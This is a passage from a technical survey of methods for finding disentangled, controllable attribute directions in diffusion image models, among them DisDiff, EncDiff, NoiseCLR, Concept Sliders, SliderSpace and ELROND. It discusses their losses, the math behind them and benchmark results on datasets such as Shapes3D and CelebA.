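To set only the floor colour, a user keeps only the floor-colour term of the sum, and the frozen model fills in the rest at random. To edit a picture, the user swaps one of its vectors for the corresponding vector from another picture and generates again with all the terms.

The diffusion model stays frozen throughout, as does the autoencoder that compresses the images in the best-performing version. DisDiff trains its encoder and decoder from scratch. Researchers must choose the number of vectors, N, in advance. On Shapes3D, which has six factors, ten vectors gave a DCI of 0.723, six gave 0.654, and three gave 0.328.

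### The reconstruction loss

DisDiff takes its first training loss from PDAE, a method for turning a frozen diffusion model into an autoencoder (Zhang, Zhao and Lin, 2022, *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Pre-trained Diffusion Probabilistic Models*). Because noise has erased part of the picture in x_t, the frozen model's prediction of the added noise ε is an average, and it differs from the true ε. PDAE trains an encoder and a second network to predict this difference. Since the frozen model can't change, the loss falls only if the encoder's vector contains information about the picture that is missing from x_t.

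DisDiff replaces PDAE's single correction with a sum of N corrections and minimises

‖ε − ε(x_t, t) + k_t · [G(x_t, z^1, t) + … + G(x_t, z^N, t)]‖

where k_t is a number fixed by the noise schedule and close to √(1 − ᾱ_t) at most timesteps. This loss makes the N vectors together describe the whole picture, but it doesn't determine how they divide the description among themselves.

PDAE also shows at which timesteps the missing information matters. Zhang and colleagues trained an unconditional model and a classifier on handwritten digits, then used the classifier to steer generation during only one range of timesteps. The model drew the requested digit only when they steered it between t = 700 and t = 400, so they gave less weight to very noisy and nearly clean images in PDAE's loss.

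PDAE does not itself produce separate controls. To change an attribute of a face, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled pictures and moved the encoder's vector in the direction the classifier learned.

### When adding the fields is exact

Adding one field per factor gives the correct joint field only if the factors are independent given the noisy image x_t. Yang and colleagues point out that the encoder computes the vectors from the clean picture x_0, so they are independent once x_0 is known. But the sampler has only x_t, and when noise hides part of the picture, knowing one factor can change the probabilities of the others.

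For example, two independent factors, f1 and f2, might each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the first coordinate is f1 plus noise and the second is f2 plus noise, neither coordinate contains information about the other factor, and the sum is exact.

Now suppose we see only one number, x = f1 + f2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1. We observe x = 0 and want to steer towards f1 = f2 = 1. When both factors equal 1, x is centred on 2, so the gradient of log p(x | f1, f2) at x = 0 is 2. The gradient of log p(x) is zero there by symmetry, so the true gradient for steering is 2.

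To get the field for f1 = 1 alone, we average over the two possible values of f2. If f2 = −1, the values are centred on 0 and there is no pull. If f2 = 1, they are centred on 2, but this case is less likely at x = 0 by a factor of e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. The average pull is 2 × 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.24. The field for f2 = 1 is the same, so the sum is 0.48, about a quarter of the correct value. The sum is too small because when x = 0 and f1 = 1, f2 is probably −1, which cancels most of the pull.

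Training can hide this error because the reconstruction loss fits only the sum of the fields. In the example, a decoder could get the sum right at x = 0 for all four combinations by giving each factor a field of 1 or −1. Each field would then be about four times as strong as the true field for that factor alone. Reconstruction would look perfect, but generation with a single field would steer the sample too strongly.

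In Shapes3D, floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, as in the first case. Object shape and scale both affect the same outline, which is more like the second case. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found shape and scale hard to learn when the diffusion model worked directly on pixels. Even for the better version, they illustrate orientation, three colours and shape, but not scale.

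### The disentangling losses

Two further losses train each field to affect only its own vector. At each training step, DisDiff picks one factor c at random and makes two estimates of the clean picture from the same x_t. One uses the frozen model alone, and the other adds only the field for z^c. The encoder turns both estimates into vectors, and the losses compare them.

The invariant loss measures how far each vector moved when the field was added. If d_k is the distance for vector k, the loss is

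L_in = −log [exp(d_c) / (exp(d_1) + … + exp(d_N))]

The loss falls when vector c moves a lot and the others move little. With three vectors and c = 1, distances of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 1.10, while 2, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.37. The loss depends on how far the vectors move relative to one another, so the others can still move, as long as they move less than vector c.

The variant loss has the same form but uses the original picture as the reference. For each vector, it measures how much closer the added field brings the estimate to the original picture's value, and it is lowest when this improvement is largest for vector c. This links the field for c to the content of z^c. Without this loss, a field could reliably change the floor colour but to the wrong colour.

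Yang and colleagues derive these losses from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another and is zero only if the two are independent. They prove that their estimate of the mutual information between z^c and z^k is an upper bound if the model's approximations are accurate enough. They replace the distances in this estimate with the cross-entropy form above because minimising the distances directly was unstable, so training with these losses doesn't provably minimise the mutual information.

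Independence alone also wouldn't identify the factors that people would name, as Locatello's theorem shows. Yang and colleagues therefore describe low mutual information as necessary for disentanglement.

The two losses get a weight that depends on the timestep:

γ = λ · ‖x̂_0 − x̂_0^c‖²

Here x̂_0 and x̂_0^c are the two estimates of the clean image, and λ is a constant. If the gradient field for c barely changes the estimate at some timestep, the losses have little weight at that timestep.

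These losses update only the decoder. The encoder trains on reconstruction alone, and presumably separates the factors because the decoder increasingly lets each vector affect only one of them. When Yang and colleagues let the losses update the encoder too, DCI fell to 0.026, perhaps because this interfered with reconstruction.

### Results on pictures with known factors

DisDiff's main tests use Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports that Cars3D has 17,568 images, covering 183 cars at 4 elevations and 24 viewing angles, and that Shapes3D has 480,000, one for every combination of its six factors. MPI3D shows an object in a controlled setting and has seven factors, including object colour, camera height and background colour. Cars3D and Shapes3D contain each combination exactly once, so their factors are independent, as DisDiff assumes, whereas factors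 such as age and glasses are not independent in real photographs.

The table compares DisDiff with the best of six earlier methods for each measure, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | FactorVAE score, DisDiff and best earlier method | DCI, DisDiff and best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.976 and 0.932 | 0.232 and 0.271 |
| Shapes3D | 0.902 and 0.877 | 0.723 and 0.708 |
| MPI3D | 0.617 and 0.465 | 0.337 and 0.292 |

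DisDiff has a clear lead only on MPI3D. On Shapes3D, its lead in DCI is smaller than the runner-up's standard deviation between runs (0.048), and on Cars3D its DCI is lower than that of the best earlier method. In every row, the best earlier method searches for directions in a pre-trained GAN, so by these measures frozen diffusion models are not far ahead of frozen GANs.

The problem lies partly in the Cars3D labels, which treat each car as a single factor although cars differ in both colour and shape. DisDiff found a vector for car colour, which has no separate label. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, consider the scores on this dataset unreliable because of this labelling.

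On CelebA photographs, DisDiff's TAD score is 0.305, against 0.299 for InfoDiffusion, a model trained with an auxiliary vector. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of DisDiff's score (0.010). Both scores are also low. Only three attributes had a variable in InfoDiffusion's vector that detected them well, so its score corresponds to an average gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best variables for detecting each one. DisDiff's images were more realistic, with an FID of 18.2 against 23.6.

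For larger face images, Yang and colleagues made two other versions of the method. One drops the reconstruction loss and learns perpendicular directions in the frozen U-Net's h-space, because a decoder trained from scratch separated factors poorly on large sets of natural images. The other uses CLIP as the encoder and a list of attribute words as conditions, which brings in outside knowledge about what the factors should be. The evidence for both versions is example images.

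### How much separation was there already?

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of DisDiff one at a time and measured the effect on Shapes3D, which helps show where the separation comes from. The comparison includes PDAE and the diffusion autoencoder, which they tested on the same dataset.

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Full DisDiff | 0.902 | 0.723 |
| Without the variant loss | 0.810 | 0.620 |
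| Without the invariant loss | 0.782 | 0.538 |
| With a constant weight for all timesteps | 0.679 | 0.426 |
| Without either disentangling loss | 0.653 | 0.414 |
| PDAE | 0.651 | 0.370 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0.174 | 0.065 |

Without the disentangling losses, DisDiff is a frozen model with an encoder and decoder trained only to reconstruct images. Its DCI is still 0.414, well above zero, so some separation appears without any loss that explicitly encourages it. But splitting the encoder's output into several vectors and fields hardly improved on PDAE's single vector. Adding the disentangling losses raised DCI to 0.723, which is strong evidence that they supplied much of the separation. The timestep weighting mattered almost as much, since replacing it with a constant weight removed nearly all of the improvement.

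The DCI score of 0.414 measures the frozen model and the trained encoder together, since the encoder was trained in both cases. DCI also does not divide into shares, so the ratio of 0.414 to 0.723 does not mean that the frozen model supplied 57% of the separation. To isolate the frozen model's contribution, researchers would have to train the same encoder and decoder beside a model that contains less information about the pictures, such as one with random weights.

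The comparison between PDAE and the diffusion autoencoder is also inconclusive. On Shapes3D, PDAE, which uses a frozen model, had a much higher DCI than the diffusion autoencoder. On CelebA, however, *InfoDiffusion* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reported a better TAD for the diffusion autoencoder (0.155) than for PDAE (0.009).

### Training the generator together with an encoder

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) built the model in *Diffusion Autoencoders* around an encoder because the noise code x_T of an ordinary diffusion model lacked high-level meaning and disentanglement. When they blended the noise codes of two faces, the pictures in between kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person.

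Diffusion Autoencoders trains an encoder and a diffusion model together from scratch, using only the noise-prediction loss. The encoder summarises each image in 512 numbers, and the noise map x_T records whatever the summary leaves out. Changing x_T with a fixed summary altered only details such as strands of hair, while changing the summary produced a different person. The model separates large-scale content from fine detail, but it doesn't give each attribute its own variable.

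Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* that making a face older in such a model often added eyeglasses, and that arching the eyebrows made the face more feminine. Most weights in the attribute classifiers were small, and they suspected that these caused the mixing. Keeping only the largest weights and setting the rest to zero made the edits cleaner. In a survey comparing their model with and without this step, 76% of answers favoured the version with it. This is a correction after training, much like Haas and colleagues' projection in h-space, and it also relies on labelled attributes.

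A powerful diffusion model can learn to ignore its auxiliary vector and generate the picture from noise alone. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues' InfoDiffusion rewards mutual information between the picture and a 32-number vector during training, and adds a second term that keeps the vectors close to a chosen distribution. On Shapes3D it had a DCI score of 0.342, compared with 0.196 for a diffusion autoencoder and 0.276 for an ordinary variational autoencoder in the same tests. Raising the weight of the second term from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score to 0.109, so the separation depended heavily on a setting the researchers chose.

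### Cross-attention without a disentangling loss

EncDiff (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing that ordinary noise prediction can separate factors. Three of its researchers also co-wrote the DisDiff paper. EncDiff's encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers. A small separate network turns each number into a token, and the diffusion model receives these tokens through cross-attention, as a text-to-image model receives words. The encoder and the diffusion model train together from scratch, using only the noise-prediction loss.

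On Shapes3D, EncDiff had a FactorVAE score of 0.999 and a DCI of 0.969. Its DCI on MPI3D was about twice DisDiff's (0.685 against 0.337), as was its TAD on CelebA (0.638). DisDiff scored higher only on the FactorVAE score for Cars3D (0.976 against 0.773). EncDiff took 11.8 seconds to generate a picture, compared with 35.3 for DisDiff, which has to run its decoder once per factor.

The DCI disentanglement score fell to 0.178 when the EncDiff researchers replaced the diffusion model with a network that reconstructs the picture in one step. It was 0.637 when they kept the diffusion model but replaced cross-attention with a layer that applies the whole code to the entire picture at once. They suggest that different noise levels limit how much information the tokens can pass on, so different factors emerge at different stages, and that cross-attention lets each token attach to its own part of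 the picture.

Cross-attention made DisDiff worse, lowering its DCI from 0.723 to 0.591. This may be because DisDiff's decoder receives one token at a time, so the attention layer has no other tokens to weigh it against.

EncDiff shows that the standard loss can be enough to separate factors if the network has a suitable structure. This result does not show that an ordinary unconditional model has separated them, because such a model has no tokens. A text-to-image model has both tokens and cross-attention, but its tokens come from captions rather than from an encoder trained alongside it. EncDiff also reports that good results on complex images remain difficult.

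### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) uses the same encoder and diffusion decoder design as DisDiff, but trains with random mixtures of vectors from different images. Its method scored a DCI of 0.837 on Shapes3D and also clearly beat DisDiff on MPI3D. The training objective evidently makes a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds to EncDiff a penalty that favours sparse dependencies between variables, which often helped more than making the variables themselves sparse.

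In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace noise prediction with flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to a picture along a straight line. They point out that this loss constrains only the total velocity, not each factor's contribution. DisDiff's reconstruction loss likewise constrains only the sum of the factors' gradient fields.

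Their model divides the velocity at each location among the tokens, using attention weights that sum to 1, and penalises overlap between the tokens' shares. The penalty raised DCI from 0.637 to 0.710 on MPI3D but only from 0.946 to 0.977 on Shapes3D. Cross-attention mattered more, as in EncDiff, and replacing it lowered DCI on Shapes3D to 0.684.

The following table gives DCI for DisDiff and three later methods, all of which train the generator itself.

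| Method | Generator frozen? | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff (2023) | Yes | 0.232 | 0.723 | 0.337 |
| EncDiff (2024) | No | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| Flow matching (2026), Chi and colleagues | No | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |
| SteeringDRL (2026), 20 tokens | No | 0.624 | 0.954 | 0.690 |

Scores on CelebA improved similarly. Chi and colleagues report a TAD of 0.913 for their method and 0.905 for DyGA, a 2025 diffusion method, compared with 0.305 for DisDiff.

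In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) present SteeringDRL and study why runs of the same model give different results. They trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 random seeds. All the runs ended with about equally good reconstructions, but they followed two patterns. In some, reconstruction improved early and the factors stayed relatively mixed. In others, reconstruction and factor separation improved together, more slowly, and the tokens attended to regions that matched the true factors.

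Rasal and colleagues suspected that the U-Net's skip connections let it reconstruct pictures without organising the tokens. Removing the connections improved separation but made reconstruction much worse. SteeringDRL instead uses adjustable connections that start almost closed, and it trains on less noisy pictures before adding the noisiest ones.

With ten tokens on Shapes3D, their rerun of EncDiff averaged a DCI of 0.828 with a standard deviation of 0.099, so a run somewhat below average would score about the same as DisDiff. SteeringDRL averaged 0.926 with a standard deviation of 0.043, but on MPI3D with ten tokens it scored slightly below EncDiff (0.602 against 0.627).

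Locatello and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the seed in variational autoencoders. This is a practical problem because choosing the best run by DCI requires the ground-truth factors, which pictures outside these datasets don't have. Rasal and colleagues suggest that a reliable measure that doesn't need labels could help tune the training schedule for new data.

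## How does NoiseCLR find directions without text prompts, and how separate are they?

Much of DisDiff's separation came from what its researchers trained alongside the frozen model. Less of NoiseCLR's separation can come from added training, because it trains only a set of vectors that replace the text embedding in frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model. It learns these vectors from about 100 photographs of one kind, such as faces, without prompts or labels. A person then tries each vector to find out what it does.

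### Learning vectors in place of words

Dalva and Yanardag choose the number of vectors in advance: 100 for faces and paintings, and 50 for cats and cars. At each training step, they add noise to a few photographs and run the frozen network on each noisy image, once with the empty prompt and once with each of several vectors as the condition. The effect of vector d_k on image n is

Δε_k^n = ε(x_t^n, t, d_k) − ε(x_t^n, t, ∅)

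This is the bracketed term of classifier-free guidance, with a learned vector in place of a prompt. The loss for one vector d_j compares these effects with each other:

L = −log [ Σ exp(sim(Δε_j^a, Δε_j^b) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(Δε_j^a, Δε_i^a) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity. The sum in the numerator runs over pairs of different images, a and b, changed by the same vector. The sum in the denominator runs over pairs of different vectors, j and i, applied to the same image. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when a vector changes all the images in a similar way, and when different vectors change the same image in different ways.

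With one pair in the numerator and one in the denominator, similarities of 0.8 within a direction and 0.1 between directions give a loss of −log(e^1.6 / e^0.2) = −1.4. If both similarities are 0.8, the two directions have the same effect and the loss is 0. In practice the denominator has more pairs than the numerator, which adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect training.

Each step compares 20 of the vectors. Training 100 vectors for faces takes about seven hours, and an edit takes about five seconds on one graphics card.

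### Different from each other, but not necessarily one attribute each

The loss favors vectors that differ from each other, but it doesn't require each vector to control one attribute. Suppose that on every face, adding a smile changes the noise prediction by an array u and making the person older changes it by an array v, where u and v are perpendicular and equally long. With one vector for the smile and one for age, the similarity is 1 between changes made by the same vector and 0 between changes made by different vectors, so the loss is −2.

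Now suppose one vector produces u + v, which makes people smile and look older, and the other produces u − v, which makes them smile and look younger. These two changes are also perpendicular and just as consistent, so the loss is again −2. Locatello and colleagues described this problem for unlabelled data, and the contrastive loss does not remove it.

If each vector still ends up controlling a single attribute, that separation must come from the frozen network or the photographs. Stable Diffusion learned from captions that name attributes one at a time, so it may respond more consistently to "smile" than to a mixture of smile and age. In that case, separate directions would be evidence about the model itself.

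The loss also favours changes that happen in the same place in every picture, because cosine similarity compares the two arrays position by position. This suits the face photographs, which are aligned portraits from FFHQ, but may work less well for cars photographed from different angles.

### Applying and adding the edits

To edit a picture, the user adds the vector's effect to the ordinary guided prediction ε̃:

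ε̃(x_t, t, c) + λ · [ε(x_t, t, d) − ε(x_t, t, ∅)]

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value reverses it, so the "age" vector can also make a person younger. For a real photograph, Dalva and Yanardag first run DDIM inversion and then use the empty prompt in place of c. The user applies the vector only during some timesteps, and the best timesteps depend on the attribute.

NoiseCLR can combine several edits by adding one bracketed term per vector, each with its own strength. As with DisDiff, the sum is exact only if the attributes are independent given the noisy image. Vectors from different domains should come closest to meeting this condition because they affect different parts of the picture. In one example, a car vector turned a car into a sports car without changing its colour, while a face vector changed the gender of the person beside it. Two face vectors affect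 the same pixels, but the examples include successful combinations of those too.

The vectors were learned only from face photographs, but they also worked on faces in paintings, and one of them turned faces into cartoons. The cartoon style must have come from Stable Diffusion. All this evidence for transfer and combination consists of example pictures, without a success rate.

### How much else changes

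To test whether each edit changes only its own attribute, Dalva and Yanardag arbitrarily picked five face directions and used CLIP to score the pictures for all five attributes before and after each edit. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with one column for each edit.

| Score | Indian edit | Asian edit | Moustache edit | Child edit | Lipstick edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Indian" | 29.8 | −10.5 | 3.6 | −37.7 | −8.9 |
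| "Asian" | 16.1 | 27.5 | −7.6 | −14.1 | −3.4 |
| "Moustache" | 8.1 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| "Child" | 5.6 | −2.0 | −13.2 | 32.8 | −0.7 |
| "Lipstick" | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 11.0 |

Every edit raised the score for its intended attribute, and in four of the five edits that score changed most. The exception was the "child" edit, which raised the "child" score by 32.8 points but lowered the "Indian" score by 37.7. The "child" edit also raised the "lipstick" score slightly more than the lipstick edit did. The moustache edit was the cleanest, and its largest side effect, a lower "child" score, is unsurprising.

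Dalva and Yanardag consider the edits disentangled because attributes that are not naturally related hardly change. The "child" direction fails by that standard because it is linked to ethnicity, which has no natural connection with age. They attribute the link to biases in Stable Diffusion, but it could also come from CLIP, which they used to score the pictures.

Fifty people also rated edits from 1 to 5. NoiseCLR scored 3.05 for disentanglement and 2.65 for edit quality, the highest of five methods on both questions. CycleDiffusion came second for disentanglement with 2.73, and Composable Diffusion, which adds the noise predictions for several prompts, came second for quality with 2.19. NoiseCLR's scores are still close to the middle of the scale. SEGA scored 1.81 for disentanglement here but 2.64 in the study of end tokens by Yesiltepe, Dalva and Yanardag, so comparisons between studies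 don't mean much.

The LPIPS distances between original and edited pictures (lower means less change) favour NoiseCLR on three of four edits.

| Edit | NoiseCLR | CycleDiffusion | SEGA | Composable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Moustache | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Gender | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Race | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

For age, CycleDiffusion and SEGA changed the pictures much less than NoiseCLR did. They may have isolated age better, or they may have barely changed how old people looked. The comparison does not report how strong the edits were, so the same doubt applies to the rows where NoiseCLR did best.

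In a further comparison, NoiseCLR had lower distances than Concept Sliders, which trains small weight changes, and Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes the prompt while reusing the original picture's cross-attention maps. The margins over Concept Sliders were small (0.12 against 0.13 for moustaches, and 0.18 against 0.21 for age). NoiseCLR's distance for moustaches was 0.17 in the earlier comparison, so changing the pictures or settings can shift the distance by more than some of the gaps between methods.

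Dalva and Yanardag could not run the method of Wu and colleagues, which trains 50 mixing weights, because it needs 48 GB of graphics memory for a single edit. They compared NoiseCLR with the pullback method of Park and colleagues, but only through example pictures. The pullback method had yielded only two face edits in Stable Diffusion.

### How many images and how many vectors

NoiseCLR still learned directions from ten photographs instead of 100, but the edits were coarser. Dalva and Yanardag suggest that ten photographs give the loss too few pairs. With 1,000 photographs, NoiseCLR learned the same directions as with 100. The photographs evidently provide a small sample of what can vary, while the frozen model provides the ability to draw each variation.

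NoiseCLR also tested the method on 100 faces that Stable Diffusion had generated from a simple prompt. The method found only eight directions, a much narrower range than it found with real photographs. The paper attributes this to flaws in the generated faces, such as crooked teeth. Another possible reason is that pictures from a single prompt vary less than real photographs.

The number of vectors also matters. With ten, NoiseCLR learned mostly broad changes such as age, race and weight, and these were slightly more mixed than the corresponding directions in a set of 100. With 50 or 100, it also found fine changes such as lipstick and eyebrow shape. Dalva and Yanardag think that having to distinguish 100 directions enforces disentanglement. This is plausible, since only so many broad mixtures can be distinct from each other. But a person has to choose the number, as with DisDiff's vectors,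 and the evidence again comes from comparing pictures.

### Three vectors and one green tie

NoiseCLR's loss rewards vectors for differing, but they do not always differ visibly. *RankT2I* (Allada and Yanardag, 2026), a later study from Yanardag's group, examined the first few face vectors that NoiseCLR produced and found that vectors 1 to 3 all appeared to add a green tie to the same man. This is only one picture, but it shows that the loss can treat directions as different when people would not. The loss compares noise predictions, and two predictions can differ a good deal while producing the same visible edit.

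Allada and Yanardag add that NoiseCLR's directions are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the strength and timesteps at which they are applied, and someone has to search for good settings to see what a direction does. A direction that seems meaningless may have been tried with the wrong settings.

RankT2I avoids the problem by using text. A vision-language model proposes hundreds of possible edits, and an editing model applies each one to a few pictures. CLIP then scores each edit on how much closer it brings the picture to the text and how similar the picture stays to the original. The method picks a varied set of high-scoring edits. Each edit has a name from the start, but the method can only find attributes that the vision-language model can describe. Dalva and Yanardag designed NoiseCLR partly for fields such as art and fashion, where the right words may be hard to find.

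### Small changes to the weights

Other methods make the network itself adjustable. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a small weight change for each attribute, mainly in SDXL. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-1 change takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The layer then uses

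W = W_0 + α · BA

where W_0 holds the original weights, B and A are the trained matrices, and α is the slider. The original weights stay fixed and α = 0 restores them exactly, but at any other setting the network computes with different weights. A slider is therefore a small, removable fine-tuning, and it provides weaker evidence about the frozen model than NoiseCLR's vectors do.

The training target uses contrasting prompts. To make a slider for age, the changed model's prediction for "person" should match

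ε(x_t, t, c) + η · Σ_p [ε(x_t, t, (c⁺, p)) − ε(x_t, t, (c⁻, p))]

Here c⁺ describes an old person, c⁻ a young one, η sets the strength, and p runs over attributes to preserve, such as a list of races. Both prompts in a bracket name the same race, so their difference should contain age but not race. Gandikota and colleagues added the list because a single pair of prompts sometimes gave a direction that mixed attributes.

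The age slider was tested on 2,500 images to measure how often an edit also changed the person's race or gender. In the table, a larger CLIP change means a stronger edit.

| Method | Race or gender changed | CLIP change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 10% | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Without the low-rank constraint | 19% | 3.18 | 0.23 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 33% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Without the list of attributes to preserve | 36% | 3.39 | 0.17 |
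| Adding the prediction for "old person" to the frozen model | 38% | 3.14 | 0.13 |

The slider had the fewest side effects and the strongest edit, so its low figures are not due to a weak edit. The last two rows are more relevant to the frozen model. When the researchers asked for an older person without saying what to preserve, more than a third of the pictures changed race or gender, with or without training. SDXL could keep the attributes apart only when someone listed them, and even then one picture in ten changed. Gandikota and colleagues call for an automatic way to choose what to preserve.

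They can also train a slider from pairs of images. One such slider changed eye size by 1.75 on their measure, close to the 1.84 difference within the training pairs. They combined as many as 50 sliders in one picture.

### Finding the sliders automatically

Concept Sliders requires a person to name each attribute, but *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not. From one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", it generates about 5,000 images, turns the model's estimate of each final image into CLIP features, and computes the principal components of those features. It then trains one rank-1 weight change, called a slider, per component. The loss is 1 − cos(Δφ, v), where Δφ is the change the slider makes to the CLIP features and v is the slider's component. Most experiments use SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that generates images in four steps, and finding 64 directions takes less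 than two hours.

NoiseCLR's loss only encourages its directions to differ, whereas SliderSpace aims each slider at a component that is perpendicular to all the others. But the components are perpendicular in CLIP's feature space, and a principal component need not match a single attribute. The sliders also have no names, so a language model labels them from examples. Allada and Yanardag found overlap among SliderSpace's sliders too. In landscapes, sliders 3 and 4 both appeared to add rows to a field of grass.

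In SliderSpace's main results, people judged grids of its images more diverse than those from ordinary SDXL-DMD in 72% of comparisons, and more diverse than those from ordinary SDXL in 65%. Each image used three random sliders at once, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a single slider changes a single attribute. There is better evidence that sliders transfer between concepts. Sliders trained on "person", with a face-recognition network in place of CLIP, also worked on "police", "athlete" and even "dog".

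### Learning from pictures before and after an edit

In *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere*, Dalva, Yesiltepe and Yanardag (2024) keep Stable Diffusion frozen, as NoiseCLR does. Unlike NoiseCLR, their method, ViDiT, uses pairs of pictures from before and after an edit to learn one vector in the text-embedding space. Most pairs come from StyleGAN2, whose separate controls make them easy to produce.

Training changes only the vector d, using two losses. One uses CLIP's image encoder E and is low when d is close to the edited picture x′ and far from the original x:

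1 − cos(E(x′), d) + cos(E(x), d)

The other is −‖ε(x′_t, t, d) − ε(x_t, t, d)‖². Minimizing it makes the frozen network's predictions for the two pictures as different as possible. The objective is indirect because neither loss measures whether d turns x into x′. The second loss still reduced side effects. Without it, LPIPS rose from 0.093 to 0.121, and some edits altered skin tone or smoothed the face. A user applies the finished vector with the same formula as in NoiseCLR.

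On 200 edits, ViDiT changed the pictures less than Concept Sliders did (an LPIPS of 0.030 against 0.121), and its results matched the requested attribute better as measured by CLIP. Forty human raters scored the two methods much closer, giving ViDiT an average of 3.36 out of 5 and Concept Sliders 3.25. The comparisons do not include NoiseCLR, although two of ViDiT's three researchers developed it.

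In a CLIP re-scoring test on 100 generated images, each of the four ViDiT edits changed its intended attribute most. The gender edit raised the gender score by 94.7 points and, as expected, lowered the "beard" score by 19.8. But the smile edit raised the "smile" score by 41.2 and lowered the "Asian" score by 20.4, and the "Asian" edit raised the "smile" score by 15.8. Dalva and colleagues say that a ViDiT direction can be only as well separated as the pairs it learned from, and that age can also get mixed with white hair or glasses because of biases in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

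ViDiT shows that one vector in the space of text conditions is often enough to reproduce a GAN's edit on new pictures. The vector often failed when the pairs differed only slightly, as with a small change to the nose or a mild smile. The pairs specify the attribute, so ViDiT's success does not show that Stable Diffusion had organised its variables that way.

### Taking directions from gradients

Two methods from 2026 compute directions from the derivatives of a frozen network with respect to its condition. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, want to know which changes to a word's embedding would account for the differences between pictures made from the same prompt. For "A picture of a dog", their method works as follows:

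1. Generate 10,000 pictures from the prompt and pick two of them at random.
2. Add noise to one and let the frozen network estimate the clean image, x̂_0.
3. Measure the squared distance between x̂_0 and the other picture, y.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the embedding of the word "dog".
5. Repeat this to collect 10,000 gradients, and split them into directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.

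If J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂_0 with respect to the embedding, each gradient is

g = 2 Jᵀ (x̂_0 − y)

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the differences that the embedding cannot control. Suppose the embedding has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises pixel A by 1, raising the second by 1 raises pixel B by 0.5, and neither affects pixel C. If the estimate exceeds the target by 2 in all three pixels, the gradient is (4, 2), and the difference in pixel C doesn't affect it.

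For large models, Skierś and colleagues collect gradients only at the highest noise level. Almost nothing of the first picture remains at that level, so the estimate should be close to an average dog, and the gradient mostly reflects how the second picture differs from that average. The user edits an image by adding a multiple of a direction to the word's embedding. The diffusion model stays frozen, and only the optional sparse autoencoder needs training.

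### Finding the right space, though not the right axes

Skierś and colleagues checked the method on a small diffusion model they trained on pictures of simple shapes. The squares varied only in colour (three numbers), the triangles in colour and size, and the circles in colour, size, and horizontal and vertical position. The correct numbers of dimensions were therefore three, four and six, and the method found three, four and eight.

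| Shape | Share of the true space that ELROND found | Share of ELROND's space that was true |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 0.968 | 0.726 |

The two extra dimensions for circles changed the pictures six to nine times as much as random directions of the same length. The small model apparently responded to them, although they corresponded to no factor in the data.

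This is a good test of whether ELROND finds the part of the condition space that matters, but it does not test disentanglement, because both measures compare whole spaces. A result that mixed size with colour in every direction would score the same as one that gave each its own direction. This limit also applies to the stability check on the large model, where independent sets of pictures gave spaces that overlapped by 93%.

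On SDXL-DMD, moving along ELROND's directions changed the pictures about three times as much as moving equally far in random directions (for cats, a perceptual distance of 0.230 against 0.068). To test isolation, the researchers had a vision-language model rate the changes in 300 pairs of pictures per method from 1 to 5. With the sparse autoencoder, the change in the intended attribute was rated 4.79, the change in the background 1.61 and the change in the composition 1.62. SliderSpace's ratings were nearly the same, at 4.67, 1.65 and 1.68. ELROND's principal components changed the background (1.87) and the composition (1.89) more than SliderSpace did.

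These ratings cover composition, background and style but not other attributes of the same object, so a direction that changed a dog's breed, age and colour together could still score well. The sparse autoencoders had between 1,425 and 1,880 active features per concept, more than anyone is likely to inspect. Skierś and colleagues report that some directions have no visible effect, that others produce only artifacts, and that a strong change to one word can affect other objects in the picture.

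ELROND's advantage is clearer for variety. ELROND applied three random directions at a time to SDXL-DMD and compared the resulting pictures with those from the full SDXL. For all five concepts tested, its sparse-autoencoder version came closer to SDXL's range than SliderSpace did (an FID of 25.1 against 38.3 for dogs). With equal computing time, it produced more varied pictures for four of the five concepts.

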